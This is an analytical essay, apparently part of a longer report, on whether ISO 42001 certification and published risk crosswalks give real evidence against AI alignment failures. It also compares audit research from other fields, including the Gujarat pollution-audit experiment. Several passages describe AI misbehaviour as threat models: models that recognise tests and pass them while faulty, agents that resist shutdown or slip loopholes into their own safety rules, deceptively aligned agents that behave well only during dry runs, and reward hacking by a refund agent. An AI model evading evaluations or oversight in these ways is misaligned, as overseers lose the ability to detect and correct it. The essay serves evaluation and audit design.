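| Pass on a test that faulty models usually recognise | 90% | 95% | 0.03 | 19.1% |

A buyer who began with a different estimate would get different percentages in the last column, but in the same order. If the buyer started at 50%, conforming records would lower the estimate to 49.5%, and a pass on the working test would lower it to about 30%.

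Model-level evidence isn't automatically better than process evidence. If the model can recognise a test, a pass is worth hardly more than tidy records, yet a buyer may find it more persuasive because it comes from an actual experiment. The 9.5% is also well above zero, because a test that misses 40% of failures leaves considerable doubt even when it works as intended.

A bad result changes the estimated chance of failure more than a good result does. If the records don't conform, the chance rises to 10 in 34, or about 29%. If the model fails the working test, it rises to 120 in 160, or 75%. An audit that finds missing risk assessments should therefore worry a buyer more than a clean audit should reassure them.

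A more thorough audit could also improve on the first row. Auditors could ask for the test behind each important requirement. If they then found conforming records for only 70% of faulty models but still for 97% of sound ones, a clean result would lower the chance that a model is faulty to about 15%.

### When several controls work together

A defender of management systems could object that this judges each control in isolation, when nobody expects an impact assessment alone to catch reward hacking. Companies run dozens of controls repeatedly and rely on one to catch what another misses, so a buyer should judge them as a set.

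This is partly right, because many weak pieces of evidence can add up to fairly strong evidence. Suppose the auditor finds conforming records for all 38 controls in Annex A, each as weakly informative as in the example above. If the results were independent, they would together lower the chance of failure from 20% to about 10%, almost as much as one pass on the working model test.

But a single company's records are far from independent. The same few people often write them, in the same format and for the same auditor, so a company with 37 sets in order will very probably have the 38th in order too. If all 38 reflect the same diligence about paperwork, the buyer learns little more from all of them than from the first.

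In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the safeguards all fail under the same conditions, the chance is 10%, the same as with one safeguard. They compared seven alignment techniques against seven general failure modes and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't cover management controls or safety evaluations, which they suggest could be valuable partly because they work differently.

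Repeating a check can even reduce confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a Roman pot made in either Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay is repeated because it is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the substance that the test detects, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. On these figures, confidence that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five positive results in a row. After 20, it falls to about 62%, because an ordinary British pot would almost certainly have produced a negative result by then.

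The same thing can happen with a model that recognises a test. In the table below, the buyer again starts from 20%, and sound models raise a false alarm on 5% of runs. In the middle column, each run has an independent 60% chance of catching a faulty model. In the right-hand column, 40% of faulty models recognise the test every time, so it never catches them, and it catches the other 60% on every run.

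| Passes in a row | Chance of failure if each run can catch what earlier runs missed | Chance of failure if every run misses the same models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 11.4% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 14.3% |
| 20 | under 0.01% | 21.8% |

With a shared blind spot, 20 passes in a row leave the buyer slightly more worried than before the first test, because a sound model would probably have set off at least one false alarm in 20 runs, while a model that has learned to pass never does. If false alarms also recur in the same models, the chance that the model is unsound stays at 9.5% however often the company repeats the test. A buyer can't tell which column a company is in from several years of unbroken passes alone.

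Repeating a check is still useful when the thing being checked changes. Running last year's sycophancy test on this year's model can catch a new fault of a kind the test can detect. The retailer also learns from sampling new tickets each month, because the agent meets new customers and may make visible mistakes with them. But a check adds information about an old blind spot only if it could fail a model that the earlier checks would pass.

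OpenAI's checks on the April update used quite different methods, but the A/B test shared a source of error with training. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was one of the new reward signals and also one of the test's measures, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery would tend to do well on that measure. The offline evaluations used different data but weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, so their good results didn't correct the error.

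The expert testers provided separate evidence because they judged how the model behaved rather than whether users liked it, and they noticed that something was wrong. The defender is right to the extent that the controls included one that could detect what the others missed. It did not prevent the release because OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable metrics. A rule about who can stop a launch when two checks disagree would have mattered more that week than another favourable result. A company can write such a rule into its management system, and an auditor can check whether the company follows it.

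## What published crosswalks say about alignment risks

Published crosswalks seldom name an alignment failure. Most have an entry for AI agents, for attacks that change an agent's goals, or for "rogue" agents, and readers have to work out whether that entry covers a model that learned the wrong goal in training. Some crosswalks show where no match was found, while others list a control for every risk.

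### Harms and activities

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, published in July 2026 by Eticas, a company that sells AI audits, sorts AI risks into 10 categories and 70 subcategories and maps them to 18 frameworks. Eticas is unusually open about how it matches risks to standards, giving each mapping one of five labels from SKOS, a web standard for linking vocabularies.

| Label | How the item in the other framework relates to the Eticas risk |
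|---|---|
| exactMatch | It is the same concept |
| closeMatch | It is similar enough to stand in for the risk in some searches |
| broadMatch | It is broader than the risk |
| narrowMatch | It is narrower than the risk |
| relatedMatch | It has some other connection with the risk |

Eticas publishes one entry in full, on systems that produce worse outcomes for protected groups. The entry has ten mappings to eight frameworks, with nine mappings labeled closeMatch and one labeled broadMatch. One of the closeMatch mappings links the risk to A.5.2, the ISO 42001 control on having an impact assessment process. Eticas avoided exactMatch there because "a harm and an activity are not the same kind of thing".

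The same reasoning rules out an exact match between reward hacking and any management clause, but Eticas doesn't take it far enough. A harm and a procedure for assessing harms are related but not interchangeable, so relatedMatch would fit better than closeMatch. The choice affects Eticas's summary table, which counts any close or exact match as "strong coverage". ISO 42001 gets this rating in six of the eight public categories, including bias and fairness. Someone who reads only the table would miss Eticas's observation elsewhere in the paper that ISO 42001 governs whether an organisation has an impact assessment procedure, "not what a model does when tested".

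Eticas is stricter about reporting missing matches. It calls its rule "named gaps over weak matches" and illustrates it by checking its taxonomy against the 12 risk areas in NIST's generative AI profile. The taxonomy covers seven areas directly and four partially, and leaves a gap for intellectual property. Its entry on leaks of confidential information overlaps slightly with intellectual property, but Eticas still reports the gap and tells users to find another framework for copyright and patents. Its test catalogue also shows an empty slot for each way a risk can arise that has no test yet.

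The paper also includes a measurement of a mapped risk. Using published results for an early version of GPT-4, Eticas reports how often the model revealed email addresses from its context. The rate was 0% when the prompt contained no example of such a leak, 51% after one example and 84% after three. Eticas grades GPT-4 on the worst result because the average, 45%, would hide how quickly the model became less likely to refuse. A buyer can judge this model-level evidence without knowing anything about the company's paperwork. Eticas mentions pilot work on tests for agents but gives no results from it.

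Eticas overstates what the mapping achieves. It says that one mapped risk "discharges evidence against all seven regimes", but four of the seven are research catalogues or vocabularies, which don't require anyone to provide evidence.

### Where agent risks go in ISO 42001

Eticas's agentic category covers systems that plan, use tools and carry out long chains of actions with little human involvement. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* reports close matches for this category in five of the 18 frameworks, weaker ones in the AI RMF and the European Union's AI Act, and none in the other 11, including ISO 42001.

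Eticas attributes the gap to timing. Standards bodies and legislators take years to agree on a text, whereas companies adopted AI agents within about 18 months. Eticas says only frameworks from 2025 or later provide direct coverage. Its table slightly contradicts this, because one of the five close matches is to AIR 2024, a catalogue of risks drawn from regulations and company policies. Given the gap, it is still sensible for an auditor assessing an agent against ISO 42001 to expect a partial result and add a framework written for agents.

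The missing match doesn't show whether ISO 42001 covers alignment failures, because Eticas spreads these failures over several categories. ISO 42001 has "strong coverage" of the reliability category, which includes a model's "alignment with expected behavior". Eticas puts loss of meaningful human control in a category it hasn't yet made public. If the retailer's refund agent rejects valid claims, one reader might classify this as unreliable output and find strong coverage, while another might classify it as an unintended autonomous action and find none.

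ai-blackteam's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a documentation page for a tool that tries to get harmful output from AI models, puts agent risks somewhere else entirely. It maps 17 categories of harm to groups of Annex A controls. The row for agents reads:

| Harm category | Control | Why |
|---|---|---|
| agentic-risks | A.10 | Third-party controls apply when agents use external tools |

This row is weak. The A.10 controls concern a company's dealings with suppliers, customers and other outside parties. They are relevant if the retailer's agent sends refunds through a payment firm, because the two companies have to agree who is responsible when a payment goes wrong. They don't address whether the agent approves the right refunds, and if the agent uses only the retailer's own tools, there are no external tools for them to cover. A.9 would have been a more natural choice, since the page's summary says it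 covers "human oversight and intervention".

The page also says that the tool's safety scan "IS part of your impact assessment". A scan can supply evidence for one, but staff still have to assess what the results mean for the people affected. The scan may well be more useful than the mapping, since it tests a real model. When it finds a way past the model's safeguards, staff can use the mapping to choose which part of the management system to examine. The risk is that a company will export the results, file them under the suggested control and do nothing further.

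FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists its own mitigations under each ISO 42001 control without stating how they relate. Under operation and monitoring, it lists eight:

- pinning the model version, so that the model can't change unnoticed
- a human feedback loop
- using one language model to evaluate another's output
- preventing and detecting data leaks
- auditing and explaining agents' decisions
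- making the system's workings observable
- protecting service quality and resisting attacks that overload the system
- alerts, including for attacks that run up the bill

The list helps companies decide how to implement the control, and several of its eight items could also expose an alignment failure. A second model that compared closed tickets with receipts might catch the refund agent's wrongful rejections, as might an audit of its decisions. But protection against overload wouldn't catch them, and a feedback loop can make a model's behavior worse, as OpenAI found when it trained GPT-4o on users' ratings. The list doesn't distinguish the items that matter for alignment, so readers have to know already which ones do.

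### Hijacked agents and rogue agents

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security flaws, released a top ten of risks for AI agents in December 2025. Two entries sound like alignment failures. The first, "Agent Goal Hijack", covers attackers who change what an agent is trying to do. OWASP (2025) gives the example of EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. The agent pursues the wrong goal, but an outsider supplied it. A filter that removes hidden instructions from incoming messages might stop the attack, but would do nothing about a refund agent that learned in training to discourage customers.

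"Rogue Agents", the tenth entry, is closer. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as "compromised or misaligned agents" that act maliciously while appearing legitimate. The two kinds of agent may look alike from outside, but they need different remedies. Changing the password helps if a thief has taken over an agent's account, but not if the agent learned the wrong goal. A crosswalk can therefore list a control for rogue agents that works only on the compromised ones.

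In May 2026, OWASP mapped its ten risks to AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents that includes technical tests as well as audits. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) describes a mapping that users can start from either a risk or a requirement, and lists goal hijacking and rogue agents among the risks. It also reports eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements. The main ones are agent identity, runtime containment, architectural monitoring, supply chain attestation and schema controls (rules on the format of data).

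Runtime containment, which limits what a running agent can reach, probably matters most for alignment. A spending cap of £50 a day works regardless of what goals the agent has learned, as long as the agent can't change the cap. Eticas gives AIUC-1 its top rating for agents. That rating is compatible with OWASP's eight areas, because a framework can closely match some agent risks and lack requirements for others. But a buyer who relied on the rating alone wouldn't know to ask about containment.

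OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), released in September, maps 51 vulnerabilities to 25 frameworks and is intended to help organisations understand "which controls address" each risk. To most readers, "address" will suggest that the control does something about the risk, but a control and a risk can share a topic without that being true.

Such a row may contain very little in what appears to be an earlier version. Guilherme Junior, in *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, describes the file that maps the agent risks to ISO 42001 as giving "A.5.2 impact assessment per entry". Assessing the impact of every risk is good advice, but if goal hijacking, rogue agents and the other eight risks all lead to the same control, the row for rogue agents contains nothing specific to that risk.

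The same project lets companies score their coverage in 60 seconds by selecting the frameworks they have adopted. It labels these scores "Self-Assessed" and unvalidated, which is a useful warning. The highest label, "Tool-Validated", requires evidence for at least 20 of that version's 41 risks, so a company could earn it without testing for rogue agents.

Some toolmakers are more candid about gaps. Sunglasses' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* compares a security scanner with OWASP's list and reports six risks covered, one partly covered and three "honest gaps", including rogue agents. Sunglasses plans to fill the gaps by scanning messages between agents and inspecting what their tools return. These checks could catch a compromised agent that passes on malicious instructions, but a misaligned agent may never send or receive such instructions. A later version of the page could therefore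 mark rogue agents as covered when the scanner detects only some of them.

### Alignment between documents

The word "alignment" causes confusion because people who write crosswalks use it to mean agreement between two texts. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping* (2025), a draft comparison of the alliance's AI Controls Matrix with ISO 42001, identifies areas of "full, partial, or no alignment". A control marked as fully aligned corresponds to something in the ISO text, but the label doesn't indicate whether a model's goals match its developers' goals.

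The three-part scale is still an improvement on an unlabelled table because it has a value for "no match". The draft also adds guidance, where appropriate, on how to fill a gap, and the alliance invited public comments on whether the mappings were accurate and complete. But "partial" has the same weakness as "intersects with", since it doesn't show which part matches.

The alliance also compares its matrix with ISO 42001 "complemented by" ISO 27001 and ISO 27002, the older standards for information security. This makes sense for a company that uses all three, but a company certified only to ISO 42001 can't assume that every "full" match applies to it, because some may depend on a security control it hasn't adopted.

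The alliance maps controls to other controls, so it doesn't claim in its draft that anything prevents an alignment failure. But a reader who sees "full alignment" beside a control on agent oversight may conclude that the oversight works.

A short disclaimer can prevent false assurance. FSI-AgentGov's *ISO 42001 mapping* relates a set of agent controls for financial firms to the standard. It states that it is an aid to implementation and "not a conformity assessment", and tells organisations to check the mapping with their own audit and compliance staff before using it as evidence for a certificate.

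### How often risk frameworks mention alignment

Mappers can match alignment failures only to measures that someone has written down, and there are surprisingly few of these. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 mitigations from 13 widely discussed documents on AI risk and sorted them into 23 subcategories.

| Subcategory | Mitigations | Share of all 831 | Documents that mention it |
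|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 15% | 12 of 13 |
| Risk management | 125 | 15% | 13 of 13 |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 50 | 6% | 9 of 13 |
| Model safety engineering | 38 | 5% | 7 of 13 |
| Model alignment | 9 | 1% | 5 of 13 |

Model alignment here means technical methods for making a system understand and follow human values and intentions. The 1% understates how much of the advice is relevant to alignment failures, because tests and monitoring systems can also detect them. The percentage also depends on how finely each document divides its advice. NIST's generative AI profile and a British government paper together supplied 373 of the 831 mitigations, or 45%. Saeri and colleagues warn that a small count doesn't make a measure unimportant or show that developers neglect it. They didn't assess whether the mitigations work, and their 13 documents didn't include ISO 42001.

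Only seven of the 13 documents explicitly link their mitigations to risks. One of these, *The Unified Control Framework* (2025), has perhaps the plainest alignment row of any of them. It pairs the control "implement AI alignment validation system" with the risk of "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values".

The row names the right risk, but the control's name describes the result a company wants, and a company can't simply buy or build a system that reliably validates alignment. It could call a set of scripted scenarios its validation system and keep excellent records, even if its models recognised every scenario as a test. To judge the row, a reader would need to know what the system tests and which misaligned models it has detected.

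### Deceptive alignment in the Berkeley profile

In February 2026, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published a profile that extends the AI RMF to agents. The profile discusses alignment failures far more directly than the other documents. It covers reward hacking, resistance to shutdown and deceptive alignment, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). One of the profile's examples is a scheming agent that helps draft its own safety rules and slips in loopholes.

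The profile attaches these risks to existing NIST items. As Speeki notes in its loss-of-control article, the profile places loss of control under Map 1.1, on a system's context, and Govern 1.7, on taking systems out of service. It also gives advice on shutdown under Manage 2.4, including automatic shutdown when an agent exceeds its authorised scope, a manual method as a last resort, and safeguards against the agent circumventing either.

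Deceptive alignment is mainly a problem for the Measure function. Speeki's *Measuring agentic AI risk* links it to Measure 1.1 and Measure 3.2. Under Measure 1.1, organisations choose metrics for their most significant risks and document the risks they can't measure. Under Measure 3.2, they track risks that current techniques can't easily assess. To catch models that cheat in evaluations, the profile recommends checking transcripts for odd solutions, restricting internet access during tests and letting outsiders read the transcripts.

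A company can therefore satisfy part of Measure 1.1 by writing down that it has no reliable way to measure deceptive alignment. But someone who sees only "deceptive alignment" beside "Measure 1.1" in a table could easily assume that the company measures it.

The misunderstanding can grow when someone adds another framework. Speeki ends the article by listing Clauses 9 and 10 of ISO 42001 alongside the NIST items. It says companies need to interpret Clause 9 as including continuous monitoring of agents' behaviour. A reader who follows the chain from deceptive alignment to Measure 1.1 to Clause 9 starts with a risk that nobody can reliably measure and ends at a clause on measurement. Speeki goes further in its companion article on agentic AI, stating that ISO 42001 "operationalises all four" NIST functions. The standard provides procedures for all four, but it doesn't supply the missing measurements.

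### The Stanford criticism

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* calls the Berkeley profile the most comprehensive public framework for agents, but argues that its controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address".

The profile recommends that people check on an agent after a certain time or number of actions. The Stanford article objects that agents don't pause at convenient points, so the important decisions may be over before anyone looks. It also objects that an agent can resist shutdown, even without wanting to survive, if shutdown would interrupt its goal, and that stopping an agent won't stop other agents it has already passed work to. Finally, the profile relies on permissions fixed in advance, even though it acknowledges that an agent's scope can grow as it works.

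The point about shutdown is the strongest, because a recommendation to prevent an agent from circumventing its off switch gives a company a goal without explaining how to achieve it.

The criticism about timing is less fair. According to PPC Land, the profile also recommends checking an agent's plans before it carries them out and requiring human review of high-risk actions. If an agent's reasoning isn't transparent enough, the profile advises treating the agent as untrusted and confining it to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't affect the outside world. These measures don't rely on the agent being cooperative. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, cites the profile favourably for considering how an agent reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself.

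The Stanford article promotes its author's own catalogue of 48 controls, and the same objection applies to some of them. One control compares an agent's intended actions with its approved ones in a dry run, but a deceptively aligned agent that recognised the dry run could behave well until it ended. Another permits only actions on an approved list. This is more robust because it doesn't depend on what the agent reveals about its plans, but the refund agent could still reject valid claims using only approved actions.

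The profile does not present its controls as a complete solution. It says that many techniques for measuring risk are underdeveloped, particularly for deceptive alignment, emergent behaviour and long-term harm. It describes alignment as a young science and warns that agents may work too fast for people to review, or come to know more than their overseers. It also predicts that commercial pressure will lead some companies to spend too little on managing these risks. A crosswalk that uses the profile's item numbers but omits these warnings claims more for the controls than the profile does.

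### Which crosswalks overclaim

The table below sorts the mappings by what a reader could reasonably take from them.

| Mapping | Closest entry to an alignment failure | How it handles coverage |
|---|---|---|
| *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* | Agentic AI | Discloses that ISO 42001 has no match, but rates some links between harms and procedures as strong coverage |
| OWASP, to AIUC-1 | Rogue agents | Discloses eight areas where AIUC-1 may fall short |
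| Sunglasses | Rogue agents | Discloses a gap in its own product |
| Berkeley profile | Deceptive alignment and loss of control | Discloses that methods of measurement are weak |
| Cloud Security Alliance | None, since it maps controls to controls | Marks partial and missing matches between documents |
| FINOS | Auditing of agents' decisions | Leaves readers to infer what each mitigation achieves |
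| OWASP, to 25 frameworks | Rogue agents | Overclaims mildly by offering controls that "address" each risk |
| ai-blackteam | Agentic risks | Overclaims by filing agent risks under third-party controls and presenting its scan as part of an impact assessment |
| Speeki | Loss of control and deceptive alignment | Overclaims by stating that ISO 42001 puts all four NIST functions into operation |

The crosswalk to ISO 42001 that NIST hosts belongs with FINOS, because its authors also leave the relations unstated.

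Candid mappings can also serve their publishers' commercial interests. Eticas benefits from pointing out what ISO 42001 leaves out because it sells audits that examine those areas, and Sunglasses presents its gaps as a list of coming features. A disclosed gap is still more useful to a buyer than a vague claim of coverage, because the buyer knows what to ask about.

This small, selective sample consists of about a dozen documents, most of them free to read online, which stand out because they mention agents, alignment or ISO 42001. Eticas cites a count of at least 74 AI risk taxonomies, and consultants and compliance software companies keep many more mappings that only their clients see. The sample therefore can't show what proportion of crosswalks overclaim. Private mappings could be more careful because clients pay for them, or less careful because fewer outsiders can check them.

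## Whether certified organisations perform better in other fields

Management-system standards for quality, the environment and workplace safety are much older than ISO 42001, and organisations use some of them to improve measurable outcomes such as injuries and emissions. Researchers have therefore been able to check whether certified organisations perform better than others. Certified organisations often do perform better, but part of the difference can exist before they seek certification.

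### Selection and effect

A certified factory might have fewer injuries than an uncertified one because safer factories are more likely to seek a certificate (a *selection effect*). Or the work of getting and keeping the certificate might prevent injuries (a *treatment effect*).

A certificate can help a buyer choose the safer of two factories whether certification improves safety (a treatment effect) or safer factories are more likely to get certified (selection). A government that wants to make certification compulsory needs a treatment effect. If the whole difference came from selection, forcing every factory to get a certificate would make none of them safer, and buyers could no longer use certificates to identify the safer ones.

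Nobody hands out certificates at random, so researchers have to approximate a fair comparison. In *propensity score matching*, they estimate how likely each site was to seek certification, given its size, industry and so on, and compare certified sites with uncertified ones that were about equally likely to seek it. In *difference-in-differences*, they compare changes over time instead of levels:

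effect = (certified after − certified before) − (uncertified after − uncertified before).

Suppose a group of certified sites goes from 50 injuries a year to 38, while a matched uncertified group goes from 50 to 47.5. Injuries fell by 12 in the first group and 2.5 in the second, so the estimated effect of certification is 9.5 fewer injuries a year, or 20% of the 47.5 the certified group would otherwise have had. If the certified group had instead gone from 40 to 37.5, it would have had fewer injuries than the uncertified group both before and after, but the estimated effect would be zero because both groups fell by 2.5.

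Neither method can rule out the effect of something else that changed at the same time. A new safety director might replace the most dangerous machines and also apply for a certificate, and the certificate's estimated effect would then include the benefit of replacing the machines.

### Workplace injuries

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) applied both methods to OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that became the basis for ISO 45001. The study combined certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies with site-level injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

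The American sites in the study that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable sites. Certification then reduced total cases by an estimated 20%, and cases in which a worker had to change jobs or take on restricted duties by 24%.

This is good evidence for management systems in general, because OHSAS 18001, like ISO 42001, requires processes and procedures and doesn't set a maximum number of injuries. The injury figures are self-reported, but employers submit them to a government agency, independently of the certification audit. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, similarly found that safety improved after certification at 211 listed American manufacturers, with larger gains in more complex operations.

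The Spanish study *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) is much less encouraging. It used a government survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of which counted as certified. The survey asked managers about accidents in the previous two years.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
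| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents is statistically significant, and it probably looks worse than it is. The averages count every firm equally, whatever its size, so one death at a certified firm with five employees adds about 0.1 to the certified average. Six such deaths would account for all of it. Once the researchers allowed for industry and size, certified firms had slightly fewer minor accidents, but these factors together explained less than 5% of the variation between firms.

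Across 51 industries, certification was more common where minor and serious accidents were more common, with correlations of about 0.62. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suspect that firms in dangerous industries adopt the standard partly to look responsible. The firms that seek certification can therefore be the riskier ones, which is a problem for buyers who rely on it. In construction, certified firms reported fewer minor accidents than uncertified firms (105 per 1,000 employees, compared with 186), but they were also larger, and larger firms tend to have fewer accidents anyway.

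The researchers surveyed each firm only once, so they couldn't compare firms before and after certification. It's also surprising that 37% of the firms counted as certified to a voluntary standard when more than a quarter of the sample had fewer than ten employees. Some managers may have misunderstood the question. The American study is better evidence about the effect of certification itself, but the Spanish one is a reason not to assume that certified firms are safer in every country or industry.

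Certification bodies have drawn broader conclusions from the American study. BSI's *Prioritizing people* (2022) discusses it under a heading that describes certification as "proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation". Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace* extends the results to safety management systems in general. Viswanathan and colleagues are more careful, calling their results "promising evidence" that ISO 45001 will also distinguish safer workplaces, even though that standard grew directly out of the one they studied.

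### Emissions and quality

Results for ISO 14001, the environmental standard, are mixed. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of pollution under the Clean Air Act, and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The "weak sword" is the standard's limited power to monitor and punish its members. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* studied about 3,700 facilities and found that joining the programme also improved compliance with government regulations.

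Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, list four studies published between 2005 and 2015 that found no relationship between adopting ISO 14001 and environmental performance. They suggest that results may depend on how much a facility initially pollutes, since a heavy polluter might seek a certificate to reduce public pressure and avoid inspections.

In the published version of their study, *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (2019), Nemati, Zheng and Hu dealt with selection by using an *instrumental variable*, which makes a facility more or less likely to seek certification but has no other influence on its pollution. Researchers can then use only the differences in certification that the variable explains, which leaves out a manager's private reasons for applying. The method depends on a good variable, which is hard to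 find. Using data on American makers of transport equipment, Nemati, Zheng and Hu concluded that encouraging large firms to adopt ISO 14001 might be an effective policy.

How well organisations implement the standard probably explains some of the disagreement. Aravind and Christmann compared certified facilities by how seriously they implemented the standard. Ferron Vilchez (2016) reports that firms that put little time or money into maintaining their environmental management systems did not perform significantly differently from firms that had never adopted ISO 14001. If half the certified firms cut their emissions by 20% and the other half keep up the paperwork but cut nothing, the average reduction is 10%, which describes neither group.

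An average effect can be real and still be a poor guide to a particular supplier. For example, a study of many certified retailers could find an average benefit from certification that comes entirely from those that check closed tickets against receipts.

For quality management, the results depend heavily on which outcome researchers measure. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched companies that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that hadn't, in a sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. According to Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues, the adopters' injury rates also fell slightly, although ISO 9001 isn't a safety standard.

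The survival result is striking but hard to interpret. A company that expects to close next year has little reason to buy a certificate, and matching companies on past records may not account for that expectation. A company can also survive while selling a mediocre product, so a buyer who cares about quality needs a study that measured it.

### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, provides unusually strong evidence about auditors. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The High Court, which introduced the scheme, tried to limit conflicts of interest. An audit firm may not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files inaccurate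 reports can lose the right to practise.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these safeguards weren't enough. Auditors and plants told them that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Properly auditing a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

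The researchers and the regulator then changed the system for about half of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, which they chose at random. For two years, these plants had audits on new terms:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, known as *back-checks*.
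- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. The table below gives the share of readings within the legal limits, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

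| Audit system | According to auditors | According to back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old one, 73% of auditors' readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of back-checks. Auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without looking too good.

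The audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. They evidently already knew how to measure pollution, and reported it more honestly when they had a reason to.

Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this as a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

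The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off a plant's utilities, compared with under 10% when pollution was below 1.5 times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

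No plant in the experiment chose which audit system it was under, so selection can't explain the results as it might in a comparison of certified and uncertified firms. But every plant was subject to audits, so the experiment compares two ways of auditing and doesn't measure the effect of auditing compared with no auditing.

The study also can't show how much each part of the new system contributed. The readings auditors reported jumped when they began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still report inaccurately, and without random assignment, a plant could still look for a lenient auditor.

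In 2015, Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors to plants at random across the state, using software that gives neither the auditors nor its own staff any say in the assignments. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national audit rules that also require random assignment but leave the amount and payment of fees to guidelines. If plants end up paying their auditors directly, the national system will lack one of the measures that the experiment tested.

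### What carries over to AI

None of these studies measured whether ISO 42001 certification changes how AI models behave. They also don't establish whether certification to ISO 27001, the information security standard, prevents breaches. A seller who cites them in favour of ISO 42001 is arguing by analogy, and the argument depends on how similar the cases are.

The analogy is reasonable for failures that people notice. A factory manager finds out about a broken arm whether or not the audit went well, so the company's monthly injury reviews are based on actual injuries. The same cycle of monitoring and correction should help an AI company respond to failures that users complain about, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. It would help much less with an agent that has learned to stop customers from complaining.

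Information security can be measured only partly, since companies can count only the breaches they discover. Suppose a company has ten breaches a year and finds half of them. After certification it has eight, but better monitoring finds three-quarters. Its recorded breaches have risen from five to six, although its security has improved. Researchers who study AI incidents will have the same problem, and it will be worse with models that conceal what they have done.

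The Gujarat results are relevant to ISO 42001 because the certified company also chooses and pays its auditor. This doesn't mean ISO 42001 auditors invent their findings. Accreditation bodies oversee them, and their clients don't face the penalties that a polluting plant does. But the Gujarat audit firms that worked under both systems show the risk of relying on qualifications. ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to have training and experience in AI. They need both, but a lack of skill wasn't the Gujarat auditors' main problem.

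An accreditation body could copy most of the Gujarat reforms by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a common fund and repeating a share of their work. It would be harder to decide what to repeat. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same chimney with the same equipment. A second ISO 42001 auditor who read the same minutes and test reports would probably find them in order again, even if the model was failing. Paying auditors to agree with that second audit would reward them for missing the same failure.

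A useful back-check would have to examine what the model did. For the retailer's refund agent, an outsider could do the monthly check of randomly chosen tickets that a careful retailer assigns to its own staff. Reward hacking of this kind therefore resembles pollution in that an outsider can measure it without relying on the company's opinion of its agent.

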